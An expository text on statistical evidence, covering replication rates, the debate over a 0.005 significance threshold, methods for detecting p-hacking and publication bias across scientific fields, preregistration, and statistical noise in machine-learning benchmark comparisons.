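*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) accepts Ioannidis's conclusion but shows that a finding becomes much more credible when other studies replicate it. If hospitals repeat all 125 significant painkiller trials, the results will be significant again for 64 drugs that work and about two that don't, so 97% of the drugs that pass twice will work.

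### Replication projects

Large replication projects have found that results with very small p-values replicate more often. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to replicate about 100 psychology studies. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi et al., 2018) reports that 23 of the 47 original findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated (49%), compared with 11 of the 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 (24%).

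*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined 103 findings from four projects, including 40 from the same psychology project. About 74% of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the others. The projects had also run prediction markets, in which researchers bet on which findings would replicate, and the market prices correctly predicted the outcome 73% of the time. Predicting replication only for findings with p-values up to 0.005 would have been equally accurate.

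*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* found that forecasts based on the original p-value were right for 76% of claims, compared with 69% for final market prices. These comparisons do not isolate results just under 0.05, because the weaker group in Gordon and colleagues' study includes p-values such as 0.01.

Lakens and colleagues point out that the weaker results may also have failed more often because of p-hacking. Even so, a single p-value near 0.05 is poor evidence that a researcher p-hacked. Huhn simulated a researcher who tests 100 people per group and adds 20 more to each group if the result is not significant. More of the extra false positives had p-values below 0.04 than between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of p-values just below the threshold in a large set of studies is more informative than a single one.

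*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which Andrew Tyner and many colleagues published in *Nature*, is the broadest test so far. They tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in six disciplines. Half of the replications had at least 99.6% power to detect the original effect. In total, 151 claims (55%) replicated, meaning the new result was significant and showed the original pattern. Another 24 produced a significant result with an opposing pattern. When each paper counted equally, the replication rate was 49%.

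Effects shrank more than you would guess from the success rate. The median correlation, a measure of how strongly two things are related, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers where the two could be compared.

Tyner and colleagues caution that regression to the mean explains part of this decline, because they replicated only positive results, which were more likely than others to have benefited from luck. They checked how strict this selection was by examining every claim in a sample of 200 papers, and estimated that 90% were significant. Choosing only positive results therefore excluded few published claims and probably explains only a small part of the decline. Most of the filtering must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to report and journals decided what to publish.

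A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. Circumstances may have changed, or the new study may have missed a real effect. The replication rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as part of the evidence for its own replication. Practical limits also affected which studies they could repeat, so the 164 papers are not a random sample.

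Reliability is hard to predict in this wider group of studies. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that predictions by people and machines had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replicability, compared with a correlation of 0.58 between market prices and outcomes in Gordon and colleagues' data.

### The proposal to lower the threshold to 0.005

In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and 71 other researchers proposed lowering the default threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Results between the two values would count as "suggestive", and journals could still publish them. They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, whereas 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 14 to 26. They also argued that the stricter threshold would greatly reduce the share of significant findings that are false. With one real effect for every ten null effects, that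 share would be at least 33% at a threshold of 0.05, but could be as low as 5% at 0.005.

Lakens and 87 co-authors replied that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose and justify their own α before collecting data. They doubted the estimate of one real effect for every ten null ones, which came from 73 psychology studies. They also noted that the difference in replication rates in the 2015 psychology project had a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive under the proposed standard. About half of the findings that met the 0.005 standard failed to replicate, so a weak threshold could not be the only problem.

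Significant results also exaggerate effects more under a stricter threshold. In the painkiller trial with 200 patients per group, the average significant estimate of a true 3-point benefit would rise from 3.3 points to 3.7.

Other critics rejected the use of Bayes factors to judge significance tests. *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) says that the proposal begs the question and changes the meaning of "power" by using the word for a Bayes factor calculated by assuming a true effect that the test would detect 75% of the time. Lakens and colleagues add that a p-value below 0.005 supports only the modest conclusion that the effect is not zero. *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV*, a blog post defending the proposal, replies that flatly rejecting the null hypothesis is not modest. Both sides still agree that a single p-value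 close to 0.05 is never strong evidence.

A more practical objection is that keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants. Lakens and colleagues fear that this would leave less money for replications and push researchers to study people who are easy to recruit, such as students, rather than groups such as patients with rare genetic variants. The table compares four ways to test painkillers with the same total number of patients, again assuming that 10% of the drugs work.

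| Policy | Drugs tested | Working drugs found | False positives | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, p < 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| One trial of the same size, p < 0.005 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 92% |
| One trial 70% larger, p < 0.005 | 590 | 47 | 2.7 | 95% |
| One trial, p < 0.05, then a repeat of every significant trial, p < 0.05 | 889 | 57 | 2.0 | 97% |

Repeating the significant trials finds more working drugs than either version of the stricter threshold and produces fewer false positives. This supports Lakens and colleagues' concern about replications, but repetition works only if someone pays for it and journals publish the failed repeats. The stricter threshold needs no second study, though p-hacking would weaken it.

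Psychologists have reduced their reliance on weak results without changing the threshold. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, P. C. Bogdan describes an analysis of 240,000 papers from 2004 to 2024. The share of significant results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 has fallen in every branch of psychology. Bogdan attributes this partly to larger samples. In social psychology, the median sample was between 80 and 100 participants for much of the decade to 2014 and has since risen to about 250.

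## How common p-hacking is across fields

Investigators estimate how common p-hacking is by asking researchers what they have done, or by looking for traces of it in large collections of results. They cannot count p-hacked studies directly, because papers rarely mention the analyses that researchers ran and discarded. Replication rates do not measure p-hacking either, since studies also fail to replicate for other reasons. Surveys and searches for traces each miss some kinds of p-hacking, and their results can depend heavily on how the investigators analyse the data.

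### Surveys of researchers

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, surveyed 143 economists anonymously. About half said they had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had run for a paper. Nearly 30% had collected more data after analysing what they had, 26% had chosen regression variables after seeing the results, 26% had changed a hypothesis to fit the findings and 18% had excluded or recategorized data after seeing how that affected the results. Roughly 30% had abandoned a study or held back a paper in the previous five years because it found nothing.

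These answers show that the practices are familiar, but not how many papers they affect. An economist who dropped an outcome once in 50 papers gives the same answer as one who does it every time. Some of the practices can also be harmless, such as leaving out an analysis because it contained a mistake. On the other hand, some researchers may not admit to bad practice, and others may not realize that the data influenced their choice of analysis.

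### The p-curve and tests for bunching

The **p-curve** is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. Without p-hacking, the curve is flat if none of the effects are real and falls as p approaches 0.05 if some are, so it should never rise. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) gives general conditions under which this holds.

Simonsohn and colleagues use the curve to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of findings. They divide each significant p-value by 0.05, which gives the probability that a significant result would have a p-value at least that small if there were no effect. They then combine the studies with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

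X = −2 × Σ ln(p/0.05).

If none of the effects exist, X follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each study. Three studies with p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 give X = 14.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. At least one of the effects is therefore probably real.

This does not mean that nobody p-hacked. In simulations by Simonsohn and colleagues, p-hacked studies of a real effect still had a p-curve that sloped clearly downwards when their original power was 79%, and moderately downwards at 45%. The curve rose towards 0.05 only when power was as low as 14%, and even then only slightly. The method can also make a literature look much stronger than it is. Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* describes a set of psychology studies whose p-curve implied an average power of 91%, although attempts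 to replicate them implied less than 40%. Its author, Schimmack, helped develop the rival z-curve method, but the replications are independent evidence.

A bunching test uses only results near the significance threshold. One version compares the number of p-values in two neighbouring ranges just below 0.05, such as 0.040–0.045 and 0.045–0.050. Without p-hacking, the range nearer the threshold should not contain more p-values than the other, except by chance.

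The **caliper test** compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold. It usually uses z-scores, which are estimates divided by their standard errors, and a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. A surplus just above 1.96 suggests that researchers or journals favoured significant results, but honest studies can produce one too. If every study in a field had 80% power, 9.4% of z-scores would fall between 1.96 and 2.26 and 7.3% between 1.66 and 1.96, so 56% of results in this window would be significant without any p-hacking. For this reason, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) leave the caliper test out of their comparison of methods in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*. A narrower window reduces the problem but leaves fewer results to count. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the standard window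 around the 0.05 threshold contained only three estimates.

### P-hacking that leaves no bump

Whether p-hacking produces a cluster of p-values just below 0.05 depends on how the researcher searches for a significant result. The table shows how often a hospital testing a useless painkiller would report p-values in three ranges.

| How the hospital gets its p-value | Below 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
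|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A test of 25 patients per group, then of 50 per group if the first is not significant | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| The first significant result among ten unrelated outcomes, or the tenth if none is significant | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| The smallest p-value among ten unrelated outcomes | 9.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Only optional stopping, in the second row, makes the p-curve rise towards 0.05. Its two tests share patients, so a p-value that just missed the threshold in the first test often falls just below it in the second. Tests of unrelated outcomes share no data, so each new significant p-value is equally likely to be anywhere below 0.05. A hospital that stops at the first significant outcome has a flat p-curve, though the number of p-values drops sharply just above 0.05. A hospital that reports the smallest of ten p-values has no such drop,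 and its p-curve slopes down as it would if the drug worked, but its false-positive rate is 40%.

Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining ...*, simulated researchers who measured several outcomes and reported only the significant ones, leaving out what the paper calls "ghost variables". When the outcomes were uncorrelated, the distribution of p-values had no hump below 0.05. Elliott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for economists who choose among regressions, datasets or ways of calculating standard errors. Researchers who stop searching once a result is significant usually leave a break in the distribution at 0.05, but they produce a hump only in special cases. Those who always choose the smallest p-value are much harder to detect.

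Some p-hacking is impossible to detect from published results, however many there are. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves this with a simple argument. Let A be the true effect in a study, measured in standard errors, and suppose that A varies between studies as a standard normal variable. Each researcher runs two tests with independent errors E₁ and E₂ and reports the larger result, which is

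A + max(E₁, E₂).

An honest field would produce exactly the same distribution of results as the p-hacked field if each study had one error, distributed like A, and the true effects were distributed like max(E₁, E₂). A reader who sees only the results therefore cannot tell whether the max(E₁, E₂) term is a real effect or the product of p-hacking.

Understating standard errors can be just as hard to detect. If all effects in a field are zero and every researcher reports half the correct standard error, the z-scores have a variance of 4 instead of 1, and 33% of them are significant. Honest researchers would produce the same distribution of z-scores in a field whose true effects are normally distributed with a variance of 3, because chance errors add 1 to the variance.

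Even the kinds of p-hacking that tests can detect are hard to find when they are rare. Faridani shows that if true effects vary over a continuous range, no valid test can reliably detect p-hacking when the share of p-hacked results is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results. For 10,000 results, that is about 1%. So although a significant test is evidence that something distorted the literature, a non-significant test is only weak evidence that nothing did.

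### Separating p-hacking from publication bias

Both p-hacking and publication bias can cause a drop in the number of results just above p = 0.05. If journals treat all significant results alike, publication bias does not change the shape of the distribution of p-values below 0.05, so only p-hacking can create a bump there. If journals prefer p = 0.01 to p = 0.04, the two are harder to distinguish, because this preference makes the curve steeper and may hide a bump. Elliott and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot separate the two using published p-values alone without further assumptions.

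Investigators can learn more by following studies from before they are written up. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, tracked 221 survey experiments that had won a competition for funding. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the selection therefore happened before papers were submitted to journals. Such records are rare, and they do not show which analyses a researcher tried.

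### Life sciences

Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used software to extract p-values from all the open-access papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They estimated that, of the p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, 54.6% in results sections and 53.7% in abstracts were in the upper half of that range. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread.

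Head and colleagues also concluded that p-hacking did limited damage. Only about 26% of significant p-values were between 0.025 and 0.05, compared with the 50% expected if no effects were real. They then examined 12 datasets from meta-analyses, which combine studies of the same question, on sexual selection in animals. These also contained strong evidence of real effects. There was a surplus of p-values just below 0.05 (p = 0.033), but it disappeared when they removed 16 results that had been wrongly reported as significant. Head and colleagues reasonably count such misreporting as p-hacking, but the remaining results show no sign of any other kind.

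Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, showed that the bump in the larger dataset depended on which p-values the analysis included. Many authors round to two decimal places, so 0.04 and 0.05 appear more often than the values around them. Head and colleagues had left out p = 0.05 because they thought many authors would not call it significant, but Hartgerink cites a study in which authors called it significant in 94% of 236 cases. Head and colleagues had also left out p = 0.045 to keep their bins the same size. Including 0.045 alone removed the bump, with 20,114 p-values in the lower bin and 18,132 in the upper one.

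Hartgerink also compared narrow bins that ended at 0.04 and 0.05 and included the rounded values. The first contained 26,047 p-values from results sections and the second 18,664, again with no sign of a bump. This test could miss a small bump, because the bins are 0.01 apart and the first should contain more p-values anyway in a literature with many real effects. Researchers with p = 0.047 may also write "p < 0.05", which removes the exact value from the data. Hartgerink accepts that p-hacking may be widespread and argues only that this dataset does not establish it.

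The conclusion that p-hacking does limited damage is also in doubt. The 2015 preprint of Bishop and Thompson's paper reports that p-hacked data could produce a falling p-curve even when many of the effects were not real. The software had also collected every p-value it found, including those from equipment checks and confirmations of well-known facts. Such p-values are often very small and are not evidence about whether a paper's new claim is true. Bishop and Thompson accept the bump as evidence that p-hacking occurs, but they do not think the data can measure its extent or consequences.

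Investigators can avoid the rounding problem by recalculating p-values from other numbers in each paper, which is impossible with software that extracts only the printed p-values. *Tempest in a teacup*, a study of organizational research, recalculates them from correlations and sample sizes.

### Economics

Economists often study policies that they cannot assign at random. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2018), in *Methods Matter*, compared four research designs in 13,440 tests from 25 leading economics journals:

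- A randomized trial assigns people to groups by chance.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the pass mark for a scholarship.
- Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changed over time in a group affected by a policy and in one that was not.
- Instrumental variables use an outside factor that affects who gets a treatment but should not otherwise affect the outcome. For example, a study of hospital care might use patients' distance from the hospital.

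Brodeur, Cook and Heyes found that selective reporting was a substantial problem in studies using difference-in-differences and especially instrumental variables, but much less of one in randomized controlled trials and regression discontinuity studies. They estimated that almost 25% of the marginally significant claims in papers using instrumental variables were misleading. One plausible reason is that this method leaves researchers more choices, including which instrument to use.

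Brodeur and colleagues could not tell from published papers alone whether authors or journals were responsible, so for the 2023 study they obtained confidential records from the *Journal of Human Resources*, which accepts about 6% of submissions. They collected 20,206 test results from manuscripts submitted between 2013 and 2018, including papers that editors rejected immediately, papers rejected after review, and the first and final drafts of accepted papers.

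Results already clustered around the 0.05 and 0.10 thresholds when the manuscripts reached the journal. The clustering was stronger in papers that editors rejected immediately than in those they sent to reviewers, but reviewers tended to favour papers with significant results. These tendencies roughly cancelled out, so results were distributed similarly in accepted and rejected papers. Since the clustering was there before the journal's review, authors must have contributed to it. They might have p-hacked or left papers with null results unsubmitted. Some had first submitted their papers to other journals and may have changed them in response to reviewers there.

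The submissions showed some of the same differences between designs. In a window around the 0.05 threshold, results from difference-in-differences were 15.5 percentage points more likely to be significant than results from regression discontinuity. The gap was 8.9 points for instrumental variables and 10.7 points for randomized trials, but neither was significant at the 0.05 level. Differences in power between designs could explain some of these gaps, because the caliper test is sensitive to power as well as to p-hacking.

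Rounding is a problem in economics too. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.020 and a standard error of 0.010, the z-score appears to be exactly 2, but the unrounded numbers could give anything from 1.86 to 2.16, or p-values from 0.06 to 0.03. Brodeur and colleagues replaced the rounded numbers with random values that would round to the same figures. All but one of their formal tests of the p-curve then showed almost no p-hacking or publication bias, although the graphs still had much the same shape.

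De Gendre and Salamanca (2026), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, reran the original analysis and mostly got the same numbers. The results held when they randomly removed small amounts of data, but some changed when they used different versions of the tests or removed papers that contributed many estimates. Their own tests supported two of the main claims, that bunching was stronger in papers that editors rejected immediately and that first and final drafts had similar distributions. In *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues welcomed the work and clarified a minor point about sample sizes.

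Faridani's test deals with rounding more directly. It measures how far the reported z-scores are from the closest distribution that honest reporting could produce, then calculates the most that rounding could have changed this distance. Faridani applied it to 19,155 results from 641 economics articles and found distortions in all four research designs, including randomized trials, that neither chance nor rounding could explain. The results of seven older tests depended on the adjustment for rounding. Faridani's findings are the strongest evidence of selective reporting in economics, but they cannot show how much of the distortion came from p-hacking or how much the reported effects were exaggerated.

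### Medicine

The same test found no significant distortion in 17,680 results that Faridani took from 5,310 large medical trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of reviews of medical treatments. The seven older tests found none either. The medical and economic datasets contain similar numbers of results, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the trials were all large, and their results could still contain undetectable kinds of p-hacking.

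In 2020, Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani studied drug trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Companies usually test a drug's effectiveness in a phase II trial before paying for a larger phase III trial. The main results did not bunch just on the significant side of the 0.05 threshold. However, phase III results were significant more often than phase II results, which could mean that companies p-hack more when approval is at stake.

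A more innocent explanation for the excess is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues linked trials of the same drugs and found that this accounted for almost all the excess among large companies. Among smaller companies, part of the excess remained unexplained, and the number of phase III results also jumped at the 0.05 threshold. This suggests some selective reporting by smaller companies, but not that p-hacking is the main reason phase III trials succeed.

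The medical literature can exaggerate effects even when researchers report honestly. In 2021 Erik van Zwet, Simon Schwab and Stephen Senn analysed 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database and estimated that the median trial had only 13% power to detect the true effect. On average, a result that was just significant at 0.05 overestimated the true effect by a factor of 1.7, a bias called the winner's curse that can occur without p-hacking.

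### Psychology since 2004

In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) examined 240,355 psychology articles and found that the share of significant p-values that were weak (between 0.01 and 0.05) fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to nearly 26% in 2024. Bogdan calculated that honest studies with 80% power would also have about 26% of their significant p-values in this range.

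Leading journals used to publish weaker results on average than other journals, but they now publish stronger ones. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report the weakest p-values. Bogdan analyzed the words in the papers and attributes about two-thirds of this difference to these researchers studying expensive or subtle topics, where strong results are harder to get.

The share of weak p-values also depends on power, so the fall does not directly measure p-hacking. In the painkiller trial, if the true effect is 3 points, 56% of significant p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05 with 50 patients per group, compared with 22% with 200 per group. A field can therefore lower its share by recruiting more people, which is an improvement in itself, even if researchers p-hack as often as before.

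The benchmark of 26% is also uncertain. freerangestats.info's *Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025) reports simulations of honest studies that planned for 80% power:

| True effects | Share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Exactly as large as planned | 27% |
| As planned half of the time, otherwise zero | 29% |
| Varying around the planned size | 16% |
| Varying half of the time, otherwise zero | 20% |

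Effects vary in any real field, so the lower figures are probably more realistic. If so, 26% could still reflect low power, p-hacking or both. The trend is good news about the strength of psychological results, but it cannot show how much p-hacking remains.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data, varies in how much it specifies. A brief registry entry might name only the treatment and the main outcome, which leaves open many of the choices that make p-hacking possible. A **pre-analysis plan** also specifies details such as the regressions, adjustments and exclusions.

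In 2024 Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes compared 15,992 test results from randomized trials in leading economics journals. Preregistered trials showed about as much p-hacking as the others, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan showed less. The detail in the plan may be what constrains researchers, but the plans weren't randomly assigned, and economists who write detailed ones may have been more careful to begin with.

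Evidence from medicine suggests a larger effect. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later (8%) did, after researchers had begun to register their main outcomes in advance. Registration would have made it harder to switch outcomes. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and standard care may also have improved, making it harder for new treatments to do better.

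A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its results are null. **Registered reports** prevent this by moving the main review to before data collection. Reviewers assess the question and the planned methods, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided that the researchers follow the plan. This also removes much of the incentive to p-hack.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some of the gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications of doubtful findings. But without selective reporting, a 96% success rate would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have very high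 power, which is implausible.

Both reforms work only if readers can see the plan and check it against the paper. According to the Association for Psychological Science article on Bogdan's work, some preregistrations never become public, and psychologists have been slow to adopt many open-science practices.

### Comparing the fields

Fields can't be ranked from this evidence by how much their researchers p-hack, because most of the studies measured different things. Faridani's study is an exception because it applied the same test to economics and medicine, and it found distortion only in economics. Within economics, the signs of selective reporting are fairly consistent, and the journal submissions and the survey both suggest that much of it happens before peer review. In the life sciences, the best-known evidence of p-hacking disappears after small changes to the analysis.

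| Field | Design | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | P-values from open-access papers (Head and colleagues) | 54.6% of p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 were in the upper half | The bump disappears when p = 0.045 is included |
| Economics | Survey of 143 economists (Brodeur and colleagues) | About half had reported only some of their outcomes or analyses at least once | No measure of how often |
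| Economics | 20,206 results from journal manuscripts (Brodeur and colleagues) | Bunching was present before review | One journal; sensitive to rounding |
| Economics | 19,155 published results (Faridani) | Distortion in all four research designs | Cannot measure the harm or separate p-hacking from publication bias |
| Medicine | 17,680 results from large trials (Faridani) | No significant distortion | Some p-hacking is undetectable |
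| Medicine | Registered drug trials (Adda and colleagues) | No bunching overall; an unexplained excess for smaller companies | Covers only the main outcomes of registered trials |
| Psychology | 240,355 articles (Bogdan) | Share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 fell from 32% to nearly 26% | Also depends on power and effect sizes |

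## Random variation in benchmark scores

If researchers repeated a benchmark comparison from the start, the new model's lead would come out slightly different. The variation has several sources:

- Another equally suitable set of test items would include different questions, some of which would favour one model.
- A new seed would change a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.
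- A second hyperparameter search might settle on different settings, since researchers can try only a limited number.
- A language model may give a different answer to the same question.
- Equivalent wordings of a prompt can produce different scores.

Papers report several kinds of error bar, and each covers only some of these sources.

| Error bar | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error calculated from the scores on each question | Test items, answer sampling | Differences in true accuracy between training runs, hyperparameter search, prompt wording |
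| Spread across repeated runs of one trained model on the same test | Answer sampling | Everything else |
| Spread across training seeds on the same test | Starting weights, data order, answer sampling | Test items, hyperparameter search, prompt wording |
| Spread across new splits of the data, with a new hyperparameter search for each | Test items and all the training sources | Prompt wording |

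A small spread across repeated runs can therefore be misleading. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run and score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Repeated runs would show no variation, yet the standard error of each score is 5 points, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Run-to-run spread is a sufficient measure of uncertainty only if the benchmark's questions are the only ones that matter.

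### A lead of 1.4 points

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions. The old model gets 80% of them right and the new one gets 81.4%. Both models are right on 1,514 questions and both are wrong on 286. Only one model is right on each of the other 200 questions (10% of the test), the new one on 114 and the old one on 86.

A **paired test** uses the difference between the models on each question, which is 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is right and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (114 − 86)/2,000, or 1.4 points, and its standard error is

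√[(0.10 − 0.014²)/2,000] = 0.0071,

or about 0.71 points. The lead is therefore 1.98 standard errors from zero (z = 1.98), and p is about 0.048.

This result is marginally significant, and a small change in the method can change the conclusion. For researchers who want a significance test, Williams recommends McNemar's test for paired right-or-wrong answers. The usual version subtracts 1 from the gap between the two models' wins, because wins come in whole numbers. That gives (28 − 1)²/200 = 3.65 and p = 0.056, which is no longer significant.

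Comparing the models' separate 95% confidence intervals would not reveal the lead, because the old model's interval of 78.2% to 81.8% overlaps widely with the new model's 79.7% to 83.1%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 points for the lead, with z = 1.12 and p = 0.26. An unpaired comparison would need about 6,200 questions to be as precise as the paired one with 2,000.

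Pairing helps because the models tend to find the same questions hard. If A and B are their scores on a question, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

An unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores but changes the gap between them much less. The covariance term accounts for this shared difficulty, which an unpaired comparison ignores. In the example, the correlation between the two models' answers is 0.68. If the models succeeded independently, they would disagree on 31% of the questions instead of 10%.

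The precision of a paired test on 2,000 questions depends almost entirely on how often the models disagree.

| Share of questions on which the models disagree | Standard error of the lead | Lead needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 0.71 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 1.00 points | 2.0 points |
| 31% (unrelated answers) | 1.25 points | 2.4 points |

Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is roughly p(1 − p) on many benchmarks, where p here is a model's accuracy. The two models in the example are more alike than a typical pair. At 80% accuracy, a typical pair would disagree on about 16% of questions, and the same 1.4-point lead would have a standard error of 0.89 points and a p-value of 0.12.

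Even with 10% disagreement, a test of 2,000 questions has only about a 50% chance of finding the new model's lead significant if the true lead is 1.4 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,000 questions.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. In reading tests, several questions often concern the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller shows how to calculate a **clustered standard error**, which allows for such groups. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 10% larger, but even that increase would lower z in the worked example to 1.8. In one of Williams's examples, classifiers judged whether a mouse was visible in each second of video. Williams treated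 the 20,343 judgements as only 176 observations, one for each mouse in each clip.

### Differences between training runs

A p-value of 0.048 applies to two finished models. Someone choosing between them needs to know only how they would do on other questions. A paper that introduces a training method makes a broader claim, that the method tends to produce better models. Williams separates the two cases because the claim about the method must also allow for variation between training runs.

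Suppose that the true accuracy of models trained by each method has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds. With one run of each method, the standard error of the lead becomes

√(0.71² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.82 points.

This lowers z to about 1.7 and raises p to 0.09. More test questions would reduce the 0.71 but not the 0.3, which only more training runs can average out.

Scores on a finite test usually vary more between training runs than true accuracy does, where true accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Jordan (2023) showed this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With full training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across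 random seeds, but nearly all of this variation came from luck on individual images. For example, 36.2% of the runs got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If those successes were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did.

Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy, which makes the standard deviation of true accuracy about 0.03 points. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

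A paired standard error already includes this luck on individual questions, because a question that flips from right to wrong between runs can create a disagreement. Adding the whole spread across seeds would count that luck twice. Using Jordan's figure of 0.03 points instead of 0.3 leaves z at 1.98 in the worked example.

Other kinds of training are less stable. When Jordan trained for only four passes through the data, the standard deviation on the test set was 0.56 points, and luck on individual images explained only 0.22. That leaves a real spread of about 0.5 points, enough to lower z to 1.4. Jordan also found large real differences between runs when fine-tuning BERT-Large, an older language model, and when the test data were of a different kind from the training data. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed. The number of pairs that differed significantly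 was higher than chance would produce on one benchmark and lower on another. The 0.3 points in the example are therefore plausible for some methods, but researchers need to measure the spread for their own method.

### The 2021 measurements

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured many of these sources of variation separately. They used five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks and predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained a model 200 times while holding the others fixed. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three methods, trying up to 200 settings per search.

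Resampling the data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training data. Hyperparameter search caused about as much as starting weights on average, although papers that report several seeds usually ignore it. The variance from resampling was close to what a simple calculation from the number of test examples predicts. This agrees with Jordan's finding that luck on individual test items matters more than real differences between runs.

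Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variation in scores on these tasks was about as large as a typical past improvement in the record score. This is good evidence that many of the records were uncertain, but it probably overstates the problem, because part of the variation from resampling cancels out when two models are scored on the same test. The models were also small by current standards, so the exact proportions may not hold for large language models.

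Running more seeds helps less than researchers might expect if every run uses settings from the same hyperparameter search. Those settings may happen to suit one method, and then all its runs benefit together. If each run has variance v and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of runs leaves half the variance of a single run. On the task where changing only the starting weights helped most, 100 such runs gave about as precise an estimate as two runs with everything randomized. Also changing the data split, data order and other random choices worked much better, and took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for repeating the hyperparameter search every time.

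Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated three ways of deciding whether a new method was better. They counted an improvement as meaningful if the new method would win at least 75% of repeated comparisons.

| Decision rule | False positives | Meaningful improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, with a lead as large as a typical published improvement | About 10% | About 75% |
| The average of 50 runs each, with the same lead required | Under 5% | About 90% |
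| A test of how often the new method wins across 50 pairs of runs | About 5% | About 30% |

A much smaller lead is convincing when it is averaged over 50 runs, but the second rule still requires the original lead. The third rule is better because its standard of proof accounts for the variation and the number of runs.

### Sampled answers and prompt wording

For a language model, the variance of the score on a question has two parts:

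total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question.

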